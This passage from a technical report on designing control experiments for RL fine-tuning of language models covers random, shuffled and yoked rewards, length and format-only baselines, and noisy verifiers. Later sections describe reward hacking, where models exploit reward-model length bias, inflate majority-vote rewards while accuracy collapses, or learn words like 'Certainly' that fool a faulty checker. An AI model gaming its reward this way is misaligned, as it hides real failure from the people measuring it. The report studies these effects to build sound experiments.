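A constant reward is a sensible control for wBC. Setting it to the average real reward keeps the average weight the same, so the effective learning rate doesn't change by accident. In GRPO, subtracting the group mean from a constant reward leaves zero, so the model doesn't change unless another part of the loss moves it. A constant reward is then useful only for testing the software. If the score changes by more than evaluation noise, something other than the reward is affecting the model.

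For a coin-flip control, the researcher randomly assigns each response a reward of 0 or 1, regardless of its content. With a fixed dataset, drawing the rewards once excludes about half the examples for the whole run, while redrawing them every epoch gives every example the same weight on average.

Coin-flip rewards can also produce updates from more groups than the real reward does. GRPO gets no update from a group whose rewards all match, and eight coin flips all match in only about one group in 128. With the real reward, more than 60% of groups produced no update by the end of Chaudhry's experiment. A coin-flip arm may therefore change the model more than the real-reward arm does, which could make random rewards look more harmful than they would if the only difference were the missing information.

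Shuffling avoids much of this problem. If three of eight responses are correct, shuffling the rewards within the group still gives three advantages of +1.29 and five of −0.77, but assigns them to responses at random. Groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect still produce no update.

In wBC, shuffling also separates the benefit of the information in the rewards, which is the difference between real and shuffled wBC, from the harm of concentrating on fewer examples, which is the difference between shuffled wBC and NLL. For the four responses used earlier, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, a perfectly fitted NLL model has an expected reward of 0.55 and a wBC model has 0.66. Averaged over all possible shuffles, shuffled wBC also has an expected reward of 0.55, but its effective sample size is 3.3, compared with 4.0 for NLL.

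Shuffling rewards among responses to the same prompt removes the information about which response is better but keeps the information about which prompts are easy. Shuffling them across the whole dataset removes both, so the researcher should state which kind of shuffling they used.

A yoked control uses two runs that start from the same model and receive the same prompts in the same order. A verifier scores the first run's responses, and the second run receives the same rewards whatever it answers. Suppose the first run gets three of eight responses right on a prompt early in training and seven of eight on a similar prompt later. The second run receives three positive rewards and then seven, even if all its own answers are wrong. A run trained on shuffled rewards would instead receive rewards that reflect its own success rate, which may never rise. Yoking therefore also controls for how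 rewards change during training.

The two runs need different random seeds for sampling. If they shared one, they would generate the same responses at the first step, and the copy's rewards would match its own responses. Yoked rewards can still contain information about which prompts are easy or hard, as can rewards shuffled within a prompt. Only drawing rewards independently removes all of this information.

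*Probe with Participation Trophies* includes a proof that if the rewards, stopping rule and other training decisions don't depend on the answer key, replacing the key with any other leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged. This guarantee fails if the researcher uses validation accuracy to choose when to stop the control run.

### Swapping one informative reward for another

Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied to Choshen and colleagues in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). According to the summary by Donato, Yu and colleagues in *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation* (2022), Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that RL made the model's predictions more concentrated. But subtracting a running average of the rewards reduced the variance of REINFORCE, and minimum risk training, another reward-based method, remained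 very effective.

Choshen and colleagues found that the model stopped learning when they subtracted a constant that made the expected reward zero, and they took this as a sign that the reward's information wasn't driving the gain. But if a method improves translations after subtracting the running average of the reward, a constant-reward effect can't explain the improvement, because a constant minus its own average is zero.

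MAD, the algorithm used by Donato and colleagues, standardises the rewards for each source sentence, so a constant reward would provide no training signal, as with GRPO. Donato and colleagues instead tested the reward's influence by training the same German-to-English model separately on each of seven rewards and scoring every trained model on all seven measures. If a reward's content matters, each model should do best on the measure it trained on, whereas the choice of reward should make little difference if training only sharpens the model.

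Each row of the table is a model trained on one reward. The table shows four of the seven measures, and higher is better for all of them.

| Training reward | BLEU | ChrF | Token F1 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 32.1 | 55.5 | 55.9 | 58.6 |
| ChrF | 32.0 | 56.5 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| Token F1 | 31.9 | 55.5 | 57.1 | 59.5 |
| BLEURT | 29.5 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 62.3 |
| Average of six measures | 32.2 | 56.0 | 56.8 | 59.9 |

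On six of the seven measures, the model trained on that measure came first. The exception was BLEU, where models trained on three other rewards each scored 32.2 and the model trained on BLEU scored 32.1. Several of the winning margins were only 0.1 or 0.2 points, about the difference between the best and worst MAD seeds on another translation task. Donato and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by its validation score on its own training measure, which slightly favours each model on that measure.

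The BLEURT result is much harder to attribute to noise or sharpening. Using BLEURT, a trained network that scores translations, as the reward raised the BLEURT score to 2.4 points above the next-best model's but lowered BLEU from 30.1 before RL to 29.5. Sharpening alone wouldn't explain why one reward raised BLEU by two points and another lowered it.

These results don't contradict Choshen and colleagues' main finding, because the algorithms differ. In Donato and colleagues' tests on nine translation tasks, REINFORCE barely changed average BLEU, from 25.9 to 25.8, while MAD raised it to 27.8. So a control with a random or constant reward has to use the same algorithm as the experiment whose claim it tests.

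A reward swap shows that the reward's content affects the model, but not that the reward measures what people want. The model trained with BLEURT clearly differs from the one trained with BLEU, but deciding which translates better would require a separate evaluation.

### Random rewards on mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. The gain with random rewards was therefore 74% as large as the gain with correct ones.

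Llama3 and OLMo2 models often gained nothing from the same rewards. In its summary for a 2026 conference, *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing RL methods on several model families and including uninformative rewards as a control.

The exact share varies, even for this model. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an earlier post by one of the researchers, reports gains of 15.8 points with random rewards and 24.6 with correct ones, a share of 64%. It also reports a gain of 21.2 points from rewarding only wrong answers. That reward is informative, since it depends on the answer key, but a model that learned to give the rewarded answers would get worse. The improvement is therefore even stronger evidence that something else raised the score.

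Random rewards may appear to help because the starting score was too low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original work, reports that replacing the evaluation prompt with meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance by 19.4% without any training. Some of the gain from random rewards may therefore come from training the model to cope with a prompt it had handled badly.

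Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about RL research more generally. They compare the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that a model trained with RL should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt. This comparison is a useful addition because it needs no training. A control reward can't replace it, because a weak starting score makes both the real and the random reward look effective.

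Other researchers dispute that random rewards reliably help. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Oertell and colleagues (2025) found no consistent improvement and sometimes a decline. Oertell and colleagues attribute the published gains to details of the algorithms and evaluations.

### Is clipping responsible?

Shao and colleagues trace the gains from random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule, which stops training from pushing a sampled token's probability up once it has risen by a set fraction, usually 20%. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, but a token at 85% never does, because its limit would be 102%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping removes more of the upward pushes on unlikely tokens. Over time, this could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

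One such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math models is to write solutions as code without running it. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of solutions that used code from 65% to more than 90%. Shao and colleagues found that these models do better when they reason in code, so strengthening the habit could raise accuracy without adding new ability. A model that lacks a helpful habit would gain nothing, which fits the weak results for Llama and OLMo.

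Chen and colleagues tested the effect of clipping by switching it off. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-flip rewards in groups of 16, following Shao and colleagues' settings. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping removes. This is less convincing than the experiment, because the ordinary part has a random direction when the rewards are random. Suppose the ordinary part has size 17 and a random direction at each step, while the effect of clipping has size 1 and always the same direction. The random updates mostly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The total effect of clipping would match it after about 289 steps. A small bias can therefore matter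 if it is consistent, but the gains without clipping show that this bias isn't necessary.

Those runs are also evidence against sharpening as a complete explanation, because accuracy improved without clipping even though entropy rose during training. Entropy fell when clipping was used. Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping mainly keeps training stable. When they trained a Llama model without clipping, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but the gradients exploded at around step 150 and accuracy fell sharply.

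### Memorised test problems

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data before RL. A contaminated model may already have memorized many of the answers, and training with almost any reward could make it more likely to produce them.

Strong evidence suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen MATH-500 problems in training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when researchers gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked for the rest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. Qwen's gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition too recent for the model to have seen.

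*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests the explanation with newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, but random rewards did not. The proposed mechanism again involves clipping. The model already gives memorised answers a high probability, but gives the required answer format a low one. Once random updates happen to teach it the format, its memorised answers count as correct and its score jumps.

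*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards make Qwen2.5 switch from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The researchers' interventions on the model's neurons suggest that this retrieval happens in the middle layers. They also found smaller gains on another mathematics test, LiveMathBench, which they tentatively attributed to format or to abilities the model wasn't fully using.

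Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't fully explain the gains, because random rewards also improved a Llama model. But the model they used was a later version of Llama, trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, and they note that both the original Llama and the model it imitated show signs of contamination on MATH-500. Its improvement therefore doesn't rule out contamination. Their result for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is more informative. It may also have been trained on the test problems, yet it didn't improve in the same way, so contamination alone doesn't guarantee a gain.

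### Stronger models and easier problems

Chen and colleagues think that the starting model's accuracy matters most. When a model is usually right, a coin flip has few wrong answers to reward. For a group of G responses with c correct ones, they calculate how much of the correct responses' total reward, measured relative to the group average, a coin flip loses compared with a correct reward:

expected loss = c(G − c)/G

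With 16 responses, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. The variance of the loss shrinks in the same proportion, which may be why accuracy fluctuates less when a strong model trains on random rewards.

The formula has two weaknesses as an explanation for the gains. First, it gives the same loss of 1.75 when only two responses are correct, although a further theorem shows that the errors are then distributed differently. Second, it measures only the signal that is lost. The 14 correct responses would receive a total of 1.75 above the group average with a correct reward, but zero on average with a coin flip, so the coin flip loses the entire signal. The formula can explain why random rewards do less damage to a strong model, but not what pushes the model towards right answers.

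The experiments support the prediction better than the derivation does. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with random rewards for 20 epochs on past problems from the AIME competition, which are harder than the original training set. Its accuracy fluctuated without improving much, while two stronger models improved steadily at first on the same problems. A control's result can therefore depend on how hard the training problems are for the model.

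### Abilities the starting model already has

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao and colleagues separated the model's accuracy from its capacity to learn. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model whose developers publish its state at many points in pretraining. The earlier one, from the end of the main pretraining stage, solved 2.5% of a set of newly generated school arithmetic problems. The later one, trained on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, solved 13.5%.

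Mao and colleagues had both checkpoints generate responses to the training problems and assigned each response a reward by coin flip. They then trained each checkpoint on each set of responses, so both checkpoints learned from the same text and rewards. They repeated this 16 times for each combination of checkpoint and response set.

| Who wrote the responses | Who learned from them | Starting accuracy | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
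|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of responses. Chen and colleagues' account can't explain that difference, because the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both learners. It may still explain why both learners gained more from the later checkpoint's responses, which were presumably more often correct.

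Mao and colleagues suggest that the later checkpoint already had most of the skills the problems require but didn't use them reliably. Some random updates happened to strengthen useful behaviour. The test problems were newly generated, so the model can't have memorised their answers, though it had probably seen many similar problems. Memorised test answers may therefore explain much of the Qwen result on MATH-500 but not every gain from random rewards.

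The prompt also affected accuracy. Another experiment replaced each training question with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, at least one of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the instruction was removed too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run. Training on meaningless questions can therefore raise accuracy, as long as the prompt specifies the kind of task.

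That instruction also specified the answer format, so some of the gain could come from learning to present answers correctly. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned to choose better among answers it could already produce. Measuring pass@k for a range of k would help settle the question, but they leave that to future work.

The gains depended on the pretraining stage. An early checkpoint gained less than one point on average from either correct or random rewards. The checkpoint at the end of the main stage gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones. After 5 billion more tokens, the average gain from random rewards was 26.8 points, but the effect was erratic from then on. Across 12 checkpoints in the later stage, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

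These explanations can all be partly right, because they concern different models and tests. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, much of the gain seems most likely to come from memorised problems and a weak starting prompt. The OLMo-2 results suggest that random updates can also bring out abilities that a model rarely uses. Such gains can occur without clipping, though clipping may affect how stable or common they are.

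### One run, the best run and the average

Rewards assigned by coin flip don't push GRPO training in any particular direction on average. Each run is closer to a random walk, and the starting model and its prompts determine where such runs tend to end up. Smaller groups increase the variance of the gradient, which for the same responses is about 1.8 times as large with groups of four as with groups of eight. The control run therefore needs the same group size as the real run.

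Final scores can vary widely between runs. When the later OLMo-2 checkpoint trained on the earlier one's responses, its best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, a gain of 66.5 points. The average gain over all 16 runs was 4.5 points, or 72 points in total, so the other 15 runs gained about 5.5 points combined, an average of less than half a point each.

A researcher who ran this control once would probably have seen almost no effect and concluded that the reward's information was essential, but could have seen a gain of 66.5 points and concluded that it was irrelevant. If one run in 16 succeeds like this, three runs with different seeds would all fail 82% of the time, and eight would all fail about 60% of the time.

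When the later checkpoint instead trained on its own fresh responses, four of eight runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. The average final accuracy across all eight was 40.3%, so the other four must have averaged between about 8% and 17%, close to the starting accuracy of 13.5%. Since it's possible that no run finished near 40.3%, it makes sense to show every control run, or at least to report how many succeeded alongside the mean.

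Reporting only the best run is worse than using too few seeds, because the researcher has to use the answer key to find that run. Mao and colleagues show that picking one of eight runs adds at most three bits of information about the right answers, but even one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one. The best run shows what random rewards can sometimes achieve, but researchers need the average to know what to expect from them and to make a fair comparison with the average of the real-reward runs.

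Charts can mislead in the same way. Some of Mao and colleagues' curves plot the highest accuracy any seed reached at each step. Such a curve may combine points from several runs and look much smoother than any of them. It is useful for showing what is possible, but no one could expect to reproduce it in a single training run.

### What each result allows a researcher to conclude

The table assumes enough seeds to distinguish real effects from chance, and it compares every arm with the same starting model.

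| Real reward | Control reward | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Improves the model | Has no effect | The gain depended on the information that the control removed |
| Improves the model | Improves it less | Part of the gain was available without that information |
| Improves the model | Improves it as much | There is no evidence that the information helped on this test |
| Improves the model | Makes it worse | The information mattered, but the gap between the two arms overstates the improvement |
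| Has no effect | Has no effect | The experiment can't say whether the reward is informative |
| Has no effect | Improves the model | The real reward may be misleading, or may produce too few updates |

The conclusion in the first row depends on which control removes the gain. If shuffling rewards within each prompt removes it, the gain depended on rewards that identified the better responses. If replacing rewards with coin flips removes it, the gain may have depended only on rewards that identified which prompts were too easy or too hard. A constant reward never has an effect in GRPO, so losing the gain with that control provides no evidence.

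Shao and colleagues' result belongs in the second row. Correct rewards improved the score by 7.7 points more than random rewards, which improved it by 21.4. The random-reward run shows how much the model could improve without information about correctness. It doesn't show how the correct-reward run gained its first 21.4 points, since a model can reach the same score by different routes.

A tie doesn't show that the reward is useless either. Random rewards did nearly as well as correct ones for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that only correct rewards brought steady gains on new problems. Before giving up on a reward, a researcher should repeat the comparison on a test written after the model's training data was collected, and on a second family of models. If the real reward does better there, the model was probably too familiar with the first test for the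 difference to show.

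## Rewarding only length, format or agreement

A reward that carries information about quality, unlike a random one, can still teach the model little beyond one easily measured feature, such as longer answers or a tidier format. Rewarding only that feature tests whether the full reward model or verifier adds anything.

### Length in early reward models

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran this control with PPO on Llama-7B models. They used three preference datasets: WebGPT, where people compared answers to open questions; Stack, where upvotes ranked technical answers; and RLCD, where a model wrote both the better and the worse replies in conversations. One arm used a reward model fitted to the preferences. Another ignored the content of a response and rewarded only

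1 − |length/L − 1|

where L is a target length of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of 12 simulated annotators then compared each model's outputs with those of the SFT model on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
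| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward came within two points of the reward model on every dataset. With 500 prompts, one standard error is about two points, so the test can't distinguish the length-only reward from the reward model.

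The simulated annotators may favour long answers, but that doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight SFT responses produced longer text than length-only PPO but had a lower win rate. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty explains the difference, because repetitive padding would move the model far from its starting point, while more descriptive answers would not.

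They also measured how much of the reward gain remained among outputs of similar length. They grouped outputs by length in 20-token ranges, then averaged the rise in mean reward from SFT to PPO across the groups, weighted by the number of outputs. This average was 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is rough because few SFT and PPO outputs had similar lengths. It was 15% with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together.

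These results concern particular reward models, and better preference data changed the outcome on Stack. Singhal and colleagues balanced that dataset so that preferred answers were not longer on average. PPO with the balanced data produced shorter answers than the SFT model and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

### Length in current reward models

More recent reward models can have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. They checked whether each model scored a correct solution higher than a wrong one, first with correct solutions of about 171 words and then with padded versions of about 477. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words.

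| Reward model | Short correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model scored no better than chance unless the correct answer was the longer one. The four newer models lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this may have overcorrected.

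The direction of the correlation with length also depends on the task. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores still correlated positively with length, at 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Such a correlation can have little effect on accuracy. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), every model preferred the longer candidate on a test of moral judgement, but adjusting for length changed accuracy by at most 0.03.

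A length-only control therefore shouldn't assume that longer is better. A reasonable target is the average length the model reaches with the full reward, whether that is longer or shorter than before fine-tuning. Other features may need their own controls. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, which a program could easily reward.

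Researchers sometimes try the reverse, keeping the reward model and subtracting a penalty for length, but the results are harder to interpret. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a current reward model, using four seeds for each of three penalty strengths. The penalty shortened the responses, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The difference between runs with and without the penalty doesn't measure the contribution of length alone, because the penalty also changed which other features the model exploited.

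### Format-only rewards

Training for reasoning models often rewards format as well as correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward that adds the two with equal weight. The format reward checks that the model puts its reasoning between the required tags. A format-only baseline keeps this reward and removes the one for correct answers.

This comparison depends on how the full reward combines correctness and format. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, but four have the right format. If the reward adds the two parts, GRPO gives those four an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the model learns format from a problem it can't solve. If format counts only when the answer is right, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends, all eight responses get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

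*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three rewards in GRPO. The first checked the answer, and the second checked only whether the response followed the conventions for presenting a mathematical solution. The third added a length bonus, which peaked at half the 3,072-token maximum and was positive only if the format was right. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests. The last column divides the gain from the format-only reward by the gain from the correctness reward.

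| Starting model | Before training | Format only | Format and length | Correctness | Format's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 | 77% |
| Llama3.1-8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 38.7 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.1 | 101% |
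| Mistral-7B (Mathstral) | 23.6 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 32.9 | 44% |

Format explains most of the gain for the Qwen models but less than half of it for Mistral. Xin and colleagues present the comparison more favourably by dividing final scores instead of gains. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the format-and-length reward reaches 97% of the correctness reward's final score, but the untrained model already reaches 87%. The format-and-length reward produces 78% of the correctness reward's gain.

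The small differences are also unreliable. The format-and-length reward beat the correctness reward by 3.8 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but more than half of that lead came from solving two more problems on AIME 2024.

The result also depends on how long training runs. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format-only and correctness arms improved together for about 15 steps, which brought roughly 85% of the total improvement. The format-only arm then barely improved, even after 100 steps. A researcher who stopped at step 15 would have concluded that checking answers was unnecessary.

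Many experiments leave this control out. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese. Their reward combined similarity in meaning with a simple check that the output didn't mix languages. Training with this reward raised the similarity score from 0.56 to 0.72. In a separate comparison, adding the language check to a reward based on word overlap and meaning raised the score from 0.23 to 0.62. The check clearly matters, but Zhang and colleagues never rewarded it alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain from 0.56 to 0.72 it would have produced by itself.

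### Dividing up the gain

Suppose the invented model from the start of the report gets these scores:

| Arm | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45 | |
| Length-only reward | 48 | 3 |
| Format-only reward | 50 | 5 |
| Full reward | 57 | 12 |

The full reward beats the better of the two simple rewards by 7 points, or 58% of the full reward's gain. Subtracting the gains from both simple rewards, which would leave only 4 points, is valid only if those gains don't overlap.

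The gains from the two simple rewards could overlap. If the starting model often runs out of space before it writes its final answer, both rewards may correct that same fault, and subtracting both gains would count the correction twice. A training run that rewards both features would then gain less than 8 points. If it scored 51, for example, the full reward would account for the remaining 6 points.

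The features may also depend on each other. Longer working might help only when the scoring program can find the answer at the end. The combined arm could then score 55, more than the separate gains suggest, and the full reward would add only 2 points. The single-feature arms can't distinguish these cases, so the combined arm is worth running.

The remainder can even be negative, as it was for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in Xin and colleagues' experiment. Noise may explain that result, but a simple reward can also contain something that the full one lacks. The answer check did not depend on length, whereas the length reward used a target that the researchers chose.

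### Agreement and confidence

Some rewards need no reference answers. In majority voting, the model answers each problem many times, and responses that give the most common answer earn a reward of 1. Other methods reward confidence. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents RENT, which rewards low entropy, averaged over the tokens in a response. This directly encourages the sharpening that constant rewards can cause by accident.

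Rewards for length, format or agreement are useful controls when testing a verifier. If a model improves as much when it is rewarded for agreeing with its own other answers as when a verifier rewards correct ones, the verifier may only be making the model more consistent.

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared several such rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and included format-only and random rewards. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests and GPQA, a science test.

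| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 50.2% |
| Random | 52.8% |
| Format only | 52.8% |
| Self-certainty, another measure of confidence | 55.5% |
| Majority vote | 55.9% |
| Low entropy (RENT) | 57.7% |

The format-only and random arms scored within half a point of each other on every test, so learning the format probably explains little of RENT's gain on this model. But no arm used correct answers, so we can't tell how much a verifier would have added.

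The models also trained on the test problems, though without the answers, except on GSM8K, which has separate training problems. On GSM8K, RENT beat the format-only reward by 9.9 points on one of the six models that Prabhudesai and colleagues tested. On the other five, the two rewards scored within about a point of each other. The results are therefore better evidence that a model can adapt to a particular set of problems than that it gets better at new ones.

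Longer training can reverse the gains. *Checking the Checkers* reports that majority voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME 2024 when the model trained on a small set of problems. But He and colleagues (2026) found that with a full training corpus, every reward of this kind eventually made the model collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one of their majority-vote runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. The review also describes an experiment in which the accuracy of sampled responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the training reward rose.

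The result of this control therefore depends on when training stops, and, as with random rewards, picking the best checkpoint requires known answers.

A little outside checking can prevent much of the damage. *Checking the Checkers* describes a method that accepts the majority answer only if a program can verify a formal proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine tests, compared with 35.56 when trained on the correct answers.

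### Corrupting a growing share of the rewards

The feature-only controls replace the reward completely. A graded test instead corrupts it a little at a time to see how much its accuracy matters:

1. Choose several error rates, such as 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%.
2. In each arm, reverse that share of the verifier's decisions at random, so that some correct responses earn 0 and some wrong ones earn 1.
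3. Train every arm from the same model with the same settings and several seeds.
4. Plot the final score against the error rate.

If the researcher reverses decisions separately for each response, the 50% arm is the coin-flip control from the previous section. A line that stays flat up to 50% means the score didn't depend on the reward being right. A line that stays high until 40% and then drops means the reward mattered but didn't need to be very accurate.

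*Checking the Checkers* summarises verifier accuracy with a statistic called J:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. J is 1 minus the sum of these rates, so it equals the average reward for correct responses minus the average reward for wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that decides by coin flip. Randomly reversing a share f of a perfect verifier's decisions lowers J to 1 − 2f. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, so its J was about 0.90. The corresponding rates for a language model verifier were 16.2% and 33.6%, which gives a J of 0.50.

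Subtracting the group mean removes any reward that correct and wrong responses receive equally, so the learning signal shrinks in proportion to J. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which changes the scale again. In theory, a model learns more slowly when J is positive but small, doesn't learn when J is 0, and gets worse when J is negative.

*Checking the Checkers* reports that in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 75.9% on MATH-500 with correct rewards, and to 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. Training with the noisy reward produced about 95% of the gain, with a J of only 0.2. Much of that gain may have come from learning the answer format, because the starting score was so low. With 50% reversed, the model didn't learn. A Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed, although at a J of 0.4 it should only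 have learned more slowly.

The effect of wrong rewards also depends on whether the errors affect whole groups of responses or individual responses. Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that reversing the rewards of up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing those of 10% of individual responses lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A researcher should therefore state which of the two an error rate refers to.

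J is also more informative than the share of correct rewards, especially for majority voting. Suppose a model answers a problem 64 times and gets it right twice. Six responses give the same wrong answer, which wins the vote, and the other 56 give various other wrong answers. The vote is right to reject those 56, so 88% of the rewards are correct. But it also rejects both correct responses and accepts 6 of the 62 wrong ones, so J is about −0.10 and training on this problem pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

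### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Reversed decisions are random errors, which means their probability can depend on whether a response is correct but on nothing else about it. Systematic errors depend on another property of the response, such as its length, format or wording. A model can learn to produce that property, so systematic errors can do far more damage than random ones at the same initial rate.

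In *Checking the Checkers*, Egashira and colleagues (2026) tested how faulty checkers affect training on controlled arithmetic tasks. With an accurate checker, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted wrong responses containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it instead accepted wrong responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model used the rewarded word at the start of training and how much extra reward the word brought.

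J measured before training can miss this problem. Suppose a checker's only mistake is accepting any wrong response that contains a certain phrase, and 1% of wrong responses contain it. J is then 0.99. If the model learns to use the phrase every time, the checker accepts everything and J falls to 0. *Checking the Checkers* therefore recommends measuring error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

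A graded test with random errors can't reveal this weakness either. A researcher who suspects that a reward favours length could run a second version of the test in which the reward accepts a growing share of wrong responses, but only long ones. If accuracy falls much faster than with the same number of random errors, the model is probably exploiting length, and a high J at the start of training isn't enough reason to trust the reward.

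## Giving each method the same data, compute and tuning

A researcher comparing two rewards can easily use the same prompts, number of rollouts and training steps for both. Comparing different training methods is harder because they need different things. Supervised training needs demonstrations, reinforcement learning (RL) needs rollouts, and a reward model needs human preferences. If one method also gets more data, compute or tuning, its better results may have little to do with the reward.

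### What the arms can share

| What the arms share | Claim it suits | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Any claim about a training method | Everything after the start |
| Prompts | The gain comes from the objective, not from new questions | Responses per prompt |
| Rollouts | The RL algorithm makes better use of samples than selection does | Training tokens and steps |
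| Training tokens | Weighting examples by reward beats treating them equally | The cost of sampling and scoring |
| Optimiser steps | The gain isn't just the effect of more updates | Batch size, and so training tokens |
| Total compute | The method makes the best use of a fixed amount of hardware | Labels and examples |
| Human labels | One kind of annotation is worth more than another | Compute |
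| Tuning runs | Any claim that one method beats another | Compute per run |

The starting checkpoint and tuning effort matter in every comparison of methods. If one method needs a round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first, both methods should start from the same base model, and the data and compute for that round should count towards the budget of the method that needs it.

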